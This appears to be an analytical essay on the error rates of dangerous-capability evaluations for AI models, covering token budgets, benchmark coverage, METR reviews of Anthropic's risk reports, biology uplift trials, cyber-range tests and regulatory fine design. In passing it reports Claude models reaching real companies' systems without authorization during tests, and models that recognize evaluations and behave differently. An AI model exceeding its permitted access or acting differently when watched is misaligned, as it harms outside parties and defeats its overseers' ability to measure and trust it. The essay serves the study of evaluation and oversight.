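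Evaluations can also miss capabilities when a model solves almost every task. If the hardest task in a test takes a person a day, a perfect score can't show whether the model could complete one that takes a month. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's short cyber suite, even under the 2.5-million cap. Without the cap, AISI could not have calculated reliable task lengths.

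METR (2026) had similar trouble in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too few and too easy to measure the limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, on past trends, and on some information from Anthropic. The judgement may well be right, but the test scores alone couldn't support it.

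### How the setup changes the score

A model's score on the same tasks can depend on the instructions, tools and software that evaluators give it. Suppose a model scores 70% on a hacking test with the standard setup and 95% with a setup that suits it better. If the threshold is 80%, evaluators would clear the model with the standard setup but flag it with the other. For misuse, the relevant setup is the best one that a malicious user could realistically build and adapt to the model.

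No single setup brings out the best performance from every model on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 999 chances to submit an answer on each task. In one condition the models learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement. Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Feedback helped most on academic questions and one set of programming tasks. Splitting the budget among many short attempts worked well for stand-alone questions but least well for tasks where the agent had to build on its earlier steps.

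Whether evaluators should give feedback depends on the capability being tested. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack worked, so a cyber test without feedback is harder than a real attack. But someone growing a virus may not know for weeks whether it worked. McFadyen and colleagues also kept their methods deliberately simple, so even their high scores are a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve.

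Question format may also matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the risks from chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. This is an extrapolation from experiments on other safety properties, and the paper lists testing the prediction as the first priority for further work.

### Faulty tests

A model also fails a task if the task doesn't work, perhaps because a server never starts or the answer key is wrong. Suppose a test has 25 tasks, of which 5 are broken, and evaluators clear any model that scores below 50%. A model that solves 12 of the 20 working tasks has a success rate of 60% on those tasks, but it scores only 48% on the whole test, so evaluators clear it. They can reduce such errors by reading the records of failed attempts and repeating any that failed for technical reasons. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, reran every attempt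 in which a single response from the model hit a 90-minute time limit.

Faults in evaluations can stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

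This fault exposed outsiders to harm rather than hiding a capability, but it shows how long a basic error in a test can go unnoticed, even at a company able to search hundreds of millions of records. The first search, itself a kind of test, missed one of the four known incidents.

### Dangers that the tests leave out

A test can't flag a danger it has no questions about. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well six widely known benchmarks covered the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The researchers had people with relevant expertise label 597 questions by hand, then used the AI model whose labels best matched theirs to label all 194,955.

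| Capability in the EU code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Only about one in 11,500 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Broader categories can make coverage look better than it is. When Prandi and colleagues grouped related items, 3,396 questions fell under weapons risks, but nearly all tested general tendencies such as lawlessness or using abilities harmfully. Likewise, the 813 questions on whether a model shares human values mostly came from philosophy exams, which test knowledge of ethical theories.

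The exact counts are uncertain because the AI labeller found only 76% of the capabilities that experts had marked in the hand-labelled sample, so a count of zero may miss a few questions. More importantly, the six benchmarks were never designed to test for dangerous capabilities, and large developers also run specialized tests for weapons and hacking. The counts show that a regulator would learn almost nothing about these dangers from a model's scores on popular benchmarks, but not that developers ignore the dangers.

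Safeguards can have gaps too. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, which automatically screen a model's conversations, had a gap for eleven months. The company then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A safeguard evaluation during that period could have missed the gap if nobody tried the requests that got through.

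### Improvement after release

An evaluation measures what a model can do with the tools and budget available at the time. After the release, users write better software around the model and computing gets cheaper, so the same model can become more dangerous. If an attack costs $5,000 in computing time per attempt and prices fall by 90% each year, it costs $50 two years later.

The number of tokens that models can put to good use is also growing. AISI mentions an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software. It made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take a human engineer weeks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of another model's computing power needs about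 25 times as much computing per task to match it. A model below California's threshold of 10^26 training operations, and so outside SB 53, could therefore match some models above it if a user paid for the extra computing.

The miss rate β therefore depends on the period it covers. A test that misses 10% of the models that are dangerous on release day might miss 30% of those that become dangerous within two years. A penalty that depends on a single test before release gives the developer no reason to test the model again later.

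### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Developers usually combine test results with other evidence, which an outside reviewer can examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. Anthropic reasons that its models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. Some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it, and Anthropic concedes that this may be more common than it believes.

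In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

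Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from its models as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring seem weaker than the public evidence suggested.

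A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have found low risk even when the risk was high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods find low risk in 95% of the cases where it is low. If they also find low risk in 80% of the cases where it is high, a finding of low risk reduces the chance of high risk only to about 8.6%. If they do so in just 10% of those cases, the chance falls to about 1.2%.

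The reviewers' reason for agreeing will also become weaker as models improve. It assumes that the capability evaluations have not missed much, so the problems of short budgets and easy tasks apply here too. When METR (2026) earlier reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has when deciding whether to release a model.

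Another METR review came close to documenting a miss. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument about this risk and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still rated the risk "low" in August, but less confidently, and its best task-based tests of this ability had become too easy for its models. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

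"Plausible" does not mean proven, and a model can cross an early-warning threshold without being catastrophic. But the November reviewers had far more information than the October reviewers, and without it an outsider would have had little chance of noticing that the company might have missed its own warning sign.

### What a clear result can justify

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators stopped too early. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true before such a failure counts as evidence of safety. Evaluators normally think of ways a model could cause harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. To conclude from its failure that the model is safe, they must assume that they considered every relevant route to harm, that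 any model able to do the harmful task could also do the proxy, and that they brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can work with weapons experts and get better access to the model than an attacker, such as a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might find routes to harm that no human has considered. The coverage counts and the effects of larger budgets suggest that the assumptions need checking for misuse too.

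A developer that wants a test that finds no danger to cover its next model must also assume that it knows which abilities will appear first as warning signs, and that the dangerous ability won't follow them too soon. If a developer tests after each fourfold increase in training compute, but the dangerous ability follows its warning sign after only a twofold increase, both can appear between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can reliably predict the size of this gap, or even whether there is one.

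Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, publish them where that is safe, and have independent experts review the justifications. If these are inadequate, development should stop. This would prevent a developer from presenting a weak test as proof of safety. But Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't yet be justified well, so a strict version of the rule would stop safe models along with dangerous ones. It might still prevent a catastrophe, but developers would gain little from making a particular model safer until someone found a way to justify the assumptions.

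Their more modest conclusion is easier to apply. Nobody should infer anything about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests without a justification. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar duty to rely on an assessment only as far as the evidence supports it. A developer could then say that its model failed to enter any of ten test networks with a certain set of tools and 10 million tokens per attempt. If the success rate had stopped rising well before the token cap, and not because of a time limit or a poor setup, the developer could say somewhat more, but still not that the model is unable to hack a company.

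## Why evaluations raise false alarms

Evaluators also flag models that are not dangerous. Nobody has measured α, the rate of these false alarms, and it may be harder to measure than the miss rate β. An attack that uses a cleared model can reveal a miss, but a false alarm is hard to detect because the developer adds safeguards to the flagged model or holds it back. If nobody then builds a weapon with it, the precautions may have worked, or the model may not have been dangerous.

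Researchers can still check whether high test scores correlate with the ability to cause harm. The best evidence comes from biology, where two teams tested the same generation of models in very different ways.

### Answering questions and working at the bench

Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they test something safer, usually a set of expert questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) took questions and computer tasks from eight such sets and gave them to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. For each task, participants could either use leading models from mid-2025 or use only the internet. With the models, their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about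 5% to 17%. Experts had taken four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three.

These scores alone would give a developer good reason to flag the models, but the 153-participant bench trial, which used models from the same period, found no significant effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

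Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The odds ratio, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, was about 0.78. A regulator that flagged models for at least doubling a novice's odds of success would have flagged these models on the questions but cleared them on the bench work.

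Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. From week two to week eight, the participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

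Different question sets also give different results on whether a model has overtaken the experts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for a model that can browse the web and run code by itself, compares several of the company's models with people on three sets.

| Question set | Human score | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | All higher, including the older GPT-4o |
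| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert) | All lower |
| Know-how that is seldom written down | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile) and 80% (experts' consensus) | All between the two |

OpenAI would have had to flag GPT-4o if the threshold were beating the average person on the virology set, but it would have flagged nothing if the threshold were the median expert's score on the protocol set.

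### What the bench trial may have missed

The bench trial is only weak evidence that the models were harmless. Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 64% of the time. It would have missed a tripling 27% of the time. By a standard approximation, reducing the miss rate for a doubling to 20% would take three to four times as many participants.

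The trial also found signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. My best guess is that the benefit is modest, but it could be large. The trial ended in August 2025, and current models are much stronger.

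Expert judgement may not be a good substitute. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed. They greatly overestimated how many people would finish and probably overestimated how much AI would help. Developers rely on similar judgements. OpenAI had seven experts each spend three to five hours with ChatGPT agent. The experts saw substantial potential for it to help people who already had laboratory experience, but thought that beginners would still lack practical skills and that the model's mistakes could delay someone by months.

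### A simulated network and a real company

Cybersecurity evaluators rely less on questions because they can let a model carry out a whole attack, but the test network may still be easier to attack than a real one. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

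Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. The test conditions matter more. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Real defenders could make attacks much less likely to succeed. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting staff who then shut the attacker out. A model that always succeeds on an undefended network would succeed about 36% of the time on the defended one. That is still a serious threat, since an attacker could try one company after another at a low cost per attempt.

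Switching off the safeguards does not make the capability result wrong, since someone who stole the model might do the same. But the result does not show that every customer can use the public version this way. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The effect of the setup error is harder to judge. The error matters only if the models could not have gained the same access on their own. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had the extra access, its failures would show that this access was not enough to make the task easy.

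AISI nevertheless says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out this level for Astra.

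The test bears mainly on the second part of the definition. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had undergone a security review and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Without human help, the models found attack paths that AISI had not prepared for them and did original security research along the way. These are good reasons to take the rating seriously, but there is still room for disagreement about whether an unmonitored network counts as hardened.

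Tests on real software and hardware gave more mixed results than AISI's range, where the model won every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" group. Flagging the model for strong hacking ability was almost certainly correct, but the Critical rating is less certain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not wait for that question to be settled and said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

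### What people can do without the model

Evaluators can measure a model's ability correctly and still raise a false alarm if they do not check what people could do without it. For example, in one virology task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers suspect that AI mainly helps people find the right source, although they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

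Web access creates a related problem, because evaluators may credit a model with reasoning when it found the answer online. OpenAI once reported that its o3 model, with browsing, scored 43% on the protocol questions. After the company did more to remove answers the model could look up, the score fell below the median expert's 42%. No flag depended on that score alone, but the drop shows how leaked answers can raise a model's score above a threshold.

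The comparison also includes other AI models, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones on short cyber tasks and about seven months behind on its cyber ranges. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios.

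A correct flag can become outdated. Suppose a developer flags a model in January for a dangerous ability, and an open-weight model gains the same ability in August. Until August, the developer's safeguards keep the ability away from attackers. After that, a determined attacker can download the open-weight model, while the safeguards still inconvenience legitimate users.

Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and a senior author of the bench trial, wrote that it would be bad news if both groups in such a trial did well. But AI would not have made the difference, he wrote, so adding safeguards to models would probably not reduce the risk much. Flagging the model would therefore be a false alarm about uplift, even though the population would be dangerous.

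But if developers compare each new model only with the previous one, each increase may look small even as the total increase becomes large. OpenAI gave this as a reason for flagging ChatGPT agent without waiting for proof.

### Flagging a model as a precaution

In July 2025, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it believed that several small improvements could together push a model past it. OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-5 a few weeks later.

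Anthropic had done something similar in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections before determining whether the model needed them. These protections were stricter than those on any earlier Claude model. Anthropic said its policy requires stronger protections both when a model reaches a capability threshold and when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. It added that it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Releasing the model under them also let the company practise using them before it was sure they were needed.

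A precautionary flag on a safe model is wrong if people take it to mean that the model is dangerous, but it can be right if they take it to mean only that the developer can't rule the danger out. Suppose a company has ten models, each with a 20% chance of being dangerous, and flags them all. On average, eight are safe. Even if the company judged the evidence perfectly, the developers and users of those eight models still bear the consequences of the flags, so all eight count towards α in an analysis of incentives.

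OpenAI's decision to flag ChatGPT agent may also have been inconsistent. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* observed that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not flagged. If the two were equally dangerous, OpenAI either missed the danger in o3 or raised a false alarm about its successor. OpenAI could argue that the new model was better at combining information from many sources. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the literature, and it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. That difference is real, but ten questions is a small sample, and the new model did no better than o3 on several other tests.

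Supporters of the decision put more weight on the consequences of being wrong. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without extensive protections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, made a similar judgement in *Risky Business*, which praised the classification as an example for other developers. Their case is strongest when the safeguards are cheap and easy to remove.

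Nobody outside the companies knows how much their safeguards burden developers and users. Anthropic's classifiers block a narrow class of weapons-related material. The company said the classifiers added "moderate" computing costs and might occasionally block legitimate requests, but its announcement gave no rate. Even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, ten of them malicious, and a filter blocks nine of those ten along with 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It blocks about 5,000 harmless questions and nine malicious ones, so more than 99.8% of the questions it blocks are harmless.

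The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how much each block hinders the user. A student may just rephrase the question, while a vaccine researcher may lose a tool that has no substitute. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards on most models at that time inconvenienced users very little but also offered little protection.

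### Whether a low score says more than a high one

Righetti has argued that dangerous capability tests are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. If a model can't answer difficult questions about viruses, it probably can't guide a beginner through making one. But if it can answer them, a sceptic can object that making a virus takes more than knowledge. Evaluators can then test whether the model solves practical problems, then whether it can teach a beginner, but the sceptic can raise a new objection each time. Righetti worried that a dangerous model might arrive before anyone had a test convincing enough to justify costly measures. He proposed working backwards from a demanding trial in which novices attempt the whole task, with or without AI.

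The argument works when the test is easier than the harmful task and evaluators bring out everything the model can do. In the earlier example, 10 of 60 models are dangerous, so any one model has a 17% chance of being dangerous. Suppose an easy test flags 9 of the dangerous models and 30 of the 50 safe ones. Then 1 of the 21 cleared models is dangerous, and 9 of the 39 flagged models are. A clear result therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 17% to about 5%, while a flag raises it only to about 23%.

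Now suppose that evaluators use too small a token budget, so the same test flags only 6 of the dangerous models and 20 of the safe ones. A flagged model still has a 23% chance of being dangerous. But 4 of the 34 cleared models are now dangerous, or about 12%, so a clear result has lost most of its value as evidence of safety.

The evidence suggests that evaluations commonly miss capabilities. AISI's agents solved some tasks only after AISI raised their token budgets. The commentary *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* adds that companies generally do not test versions trained specifically to excel at a dangerous task, so test scores may understate what a model could do.

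Righetti's argument fits biology better than cybersecurity. Someone using a model that scores high on biology questions must still do the laboratory work, while a model that breaks into a realistic network has already done most of what an attacker would want. A failure on a hacking test may only reflect a small token budget, so a high score on a realistic test is often more informative than a failure.

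The bench trial also shows a drawback of the harder tests that Righetti wants. Bench work is much closer to the real danger than a set of questions, so success at it would be more convincing evidence of harm. But so few novices finished that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of their odds of finishing. If evaluators make a test harder in order to avoid false alarms, they need many more participants, or they will miss dangerous models more often.

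## Safe developers penalised and dangerous models cleared by luck

### Who receives the penalty

Suppose evaluators test 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, with the fairly good test from the earlier examples (α = 0.1, β = 0.3). On average they flag 3.5 of the dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, so about 73% of the 13 flagged models are safe. They clear the other 87, of which 1.5 on average are dangerous. If each flag costs a developer €100 million, developers of safe models lose €950 million in total and developers of dangerous ones €350 million.

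The test is still informative. A dangerous model is seven times as likely to be flagged as a safe one, and a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 27%. Most flagged models are safe only because there are 19 times as many safe models as dangerous ones. With other base rates, the share of flagged models that are dangerous can be very different.

| Dangerous models per 100 | Models flagged | Share of flagged models that are safe | Dangerous models cleared | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
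|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 93% | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 13 | 73% | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 22 | 36% | 6 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 40 | 12.5% | 15 | 25% |

Most flagged models are safe whenever fewer than one model in eight is dangerous. Nobody knows what share of today's most capable models is dangerous, so nobody can say which row of the table applies to them.

The condition for deterrence does not depend on the base rate, so a given penalty gives each developer the same incentive in every row. But a penalty that works lowers the base rate. If it persuades the five developers of dangerous models to make them safe, evaluators will flag 10 of the 100 models on average, and every flag will be a false alarm. The records would then show only mistaken penalties, just as they would if no developer had ever been tempted to release a dangerous model. A high share of mistaken flags is therefore poor evidence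 that a penalty is useless.

### Luck over repeated tests

If the false positive rate (α) is 0.1 and errors are independent, a developer that releases four safe models a year has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm that year. With six releases, the chance is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), and over two years of six releases each it is 72%. If each flag costs €100 million, a developer releasing six safe models a year has an expected annual loss of €60 million.

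The developer of a dangerous model benefits from repeated testing if passing once is enough to be cleared. With β at 0.3, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7³), and five give 83%. A developer may get several attempts even where the rules allow no formal retest, for example by submitting slightly different versions of one model.

These figures assume that each test result is independent of the others. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a model that fails on one sample of test data may well pass on another. Errors of that kind vary between attempts, but many of the misses described earlier have a lasting cause, such as a token budget that is too small or a danger that no question covers, and will recur when the test is repeated.

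Suppose the test always misses 20% of dangerous models because of a gap in its questions, and misses each of the others 12.5% of the time by chance, so β is still 0.3. Three attempts now give a dangerous model a 46% chance of being cleared at least once, instead of 66%. If every miss came from the gap, the chance would stay at 30% however many times the developer tried.

False alarms can also have a lasting cause. A company that specializes in biology may train all its models on research papers that make them score high on virology questions. If α is 0.1 because the test always flags the models of one safe developer in ten, nine developers never have a false alarm and the tenth has six a year. The average is still 0.6 per developer, but one company bears the whole loss and would probably leave the market or stop working on biology.

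Errors can also be linked across companies. If all evaluators adopt the same faulty set of tasks, they may flag several safe developers in the same month, and a regulator could mistake this for a sudden rise in danger. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (2026) deals with a regulator that faces many applicants at once, and mostly avoids assuming that their data are independent. This precaution makes sense for AI because a handful of organisations write most of the tests.

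### Who chooses to be tested

The 100 developers in the example submitted their models whatever their odds of passing. In practice, a company can look at the test and decide whether to take it. Statisticians call the study of such decisions principal-agent hypothesis testing. The principal is a regulator who sets the test, and the agent is a company that knows more about its product than the regulator. The company pays for the test and earns money only if the product passes.

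*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with drug trials. In its example, a $10 million trial leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to earn $5 million from a lucky result, which is less than the trial costs, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same trial has an expected return of $50 million, so the company runs it. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

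Submitting a useless drug is unprofitable when its chance of approval is lower than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. Tetenov (2016) showed how to discourage bad proposals by tying the approval threshold to these two amounts, according to *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), which extends that work. Approving a useless drug corresponds to a miss in a dangerous capability evaluation.

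Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of three procedures at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assumed that the final trials cost $50 million and calculated what a company would expect to gain by submitting a known placebo.

| Procedure | Chance that a placebo is approved | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
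| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | About $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial that succeeded and one that did not. Bates and colleagues also left out several deterrents to bluffing, including lawsuits, reluctant insurers, damage to a company's reputation and penalties for knowingly testing a useless drug, so their figures overstate the temptation to bluff. The figures still show that a test strict enough for an ordinary product can be too lax for a very profitable one.

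### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose a developer knows that its model is dangerous. The model is worth €1 billion if evaluators clear it and nothing if they flag it, because a flag blocks the release. Submitting the model for testing costs €50 million in staff time, preparation and delay. If the probability that evaluators clear a dangerous model, β, is 0.3, the developer expects to gain 0.3 × €1 billion − €50 million = €250 million, so it submits the model.

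A regulator could keep this developer out without a fine by improving the test until β falls below 0.05, the cost of entry divided by the value of a clear result. Alternatively, the regulator could leave β at 0.3 and fine the developers of flagged models. This developer would pay the fine 70% of the time, so a fine above €250 million ÷ 0.7, or about €357 million, would make entry unprofitable.

| Value of a dangerous model if cleared | Expected gain without a fine (β = 0.3) | β needed without a fine | Fine needed with β = 0.3 |
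|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | −€20 million | Below 50% | None |
| €1 billion | €250 million | Below 5% | €357 million |
| €10 billion | €2.95 billion | Below 0.5% | €4.2 billion |

If the €600 million maximum fine in the earlier EU example depended on test results, it would keep out models known to be dangerous and worth up to about €1.6 billion.

The fine also deters developers from submitting some safe models. With α at 0.1 and no fine, submitting a safe model pays if the model is worth at least €56 million. A fine of €357 million raises that threshold to €95 million. Developers would no longer submit safe models worth between those amounts, which are more likely to come from small companies or serve specialized users.

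The cost of entry may be much lower than €50 million. AISI paid about $10 per attempt in its cyber tests, and a developer that has already built a model for commercial reasons loses little by submitting it. If entry costs €1 million, β has to fall below 0.1% to deter a developer from submitting a dangerous model worth €1 billion, and no evaluator could honestly promise that today. Drug regulators have an advantage because large trials are expensive, so the cost of a trial provides much of the deterrence that would have to come from fines for AI.

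### Which costs to count

Development costs matter if the company knows before training that the model will be dangerous. Suppose training costs another €450 million, for a total of €500 million. The company would not begin, because it would expect to earn only €300 million (0.3 × €1 billion) from the chance of a lucky result. But once it has spent the training money, it can't recover it, and it again expects to gain €250 million by entering the test. Developers usually discover a model's abilities during or after training, so the relevant cost is normally the remaining €50 million.

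Researchers who study drug trials reach different conclusions for a similar reason. Tetenov used average costs and profits and found that an error rate of up to 15% would still discourage companies from testing drugs they knew were useless. Bates and colleagues worried about unusually cheap trials of unusually profitable drugs, since a company hoping to get an ineffective drug approved by luck could pick a candidate it had already abandoned and test it as cheaply as possible.

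In the model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), companies choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. Companies with ineffective drugs stop applying once the test reaches a critical threshold of strictness. Making the test stricter than that keeps out no more ineffective drugs, but it discourages companies with effective drugs that would earn too little. The best threshold in the model is therefore never stricter than the critical one, though it may be looser if the regulator cares enough about losing effective drugs.

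They estimated the critical threshold from public figures on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. For cancer drugs, they used a median fixed cost of $648 million plus about $136,000 per trial participant. The usual threshold of 0.05, which passes about one useless drug in 20, was close to the critical threshold for drugs with median revenue in each category. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 0.1 and 0.2, so the usual rule may keep out effective drugs without stopping any bad ones. The cost and revenue data vary widely, and one threshold can't suit every drug, so these results are only a rough guide.

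A looser threshold would make it worthwhile to submit an ineffective drug that could earn $25 billion. Hossain and colleagues reply that such a drug is unlikely to earn that much, because doctors and later monitoring would generally expose it. That reply doesn't carry over to AI, because customers may prefer a dangerous model. The skill that helps a model attack a network also helps it repair software, so the most dangerous models may be among the most valuable, and a regulator can't count on the market to remove the reward for passing an evaluation by luck.

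### Developers who are unsure or dislike risk

The €357 million fine deters only developers that are certain their model is dangerous, and few are. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its €1 billion model is dangerous. Evaluators will clear the model with probability 0.6, so the developer expects to gain about €407 million even with the fine. The fine would have to exceed €1.375 billion to deter this developer.

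*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) studies companies that are unsure whether their products are good. A company seeks approval only if it thinks its product is not too likely to be bad, and the regulator can use this to calculate the largest possible share of bad products among those it approves. Under the paper's assumptions, keeping that share low typically requires a stricter test than one that only deters companies certain their product is bad. This qualifies the advice of Hossain and colleagues, who assume that companies know how good their products are.

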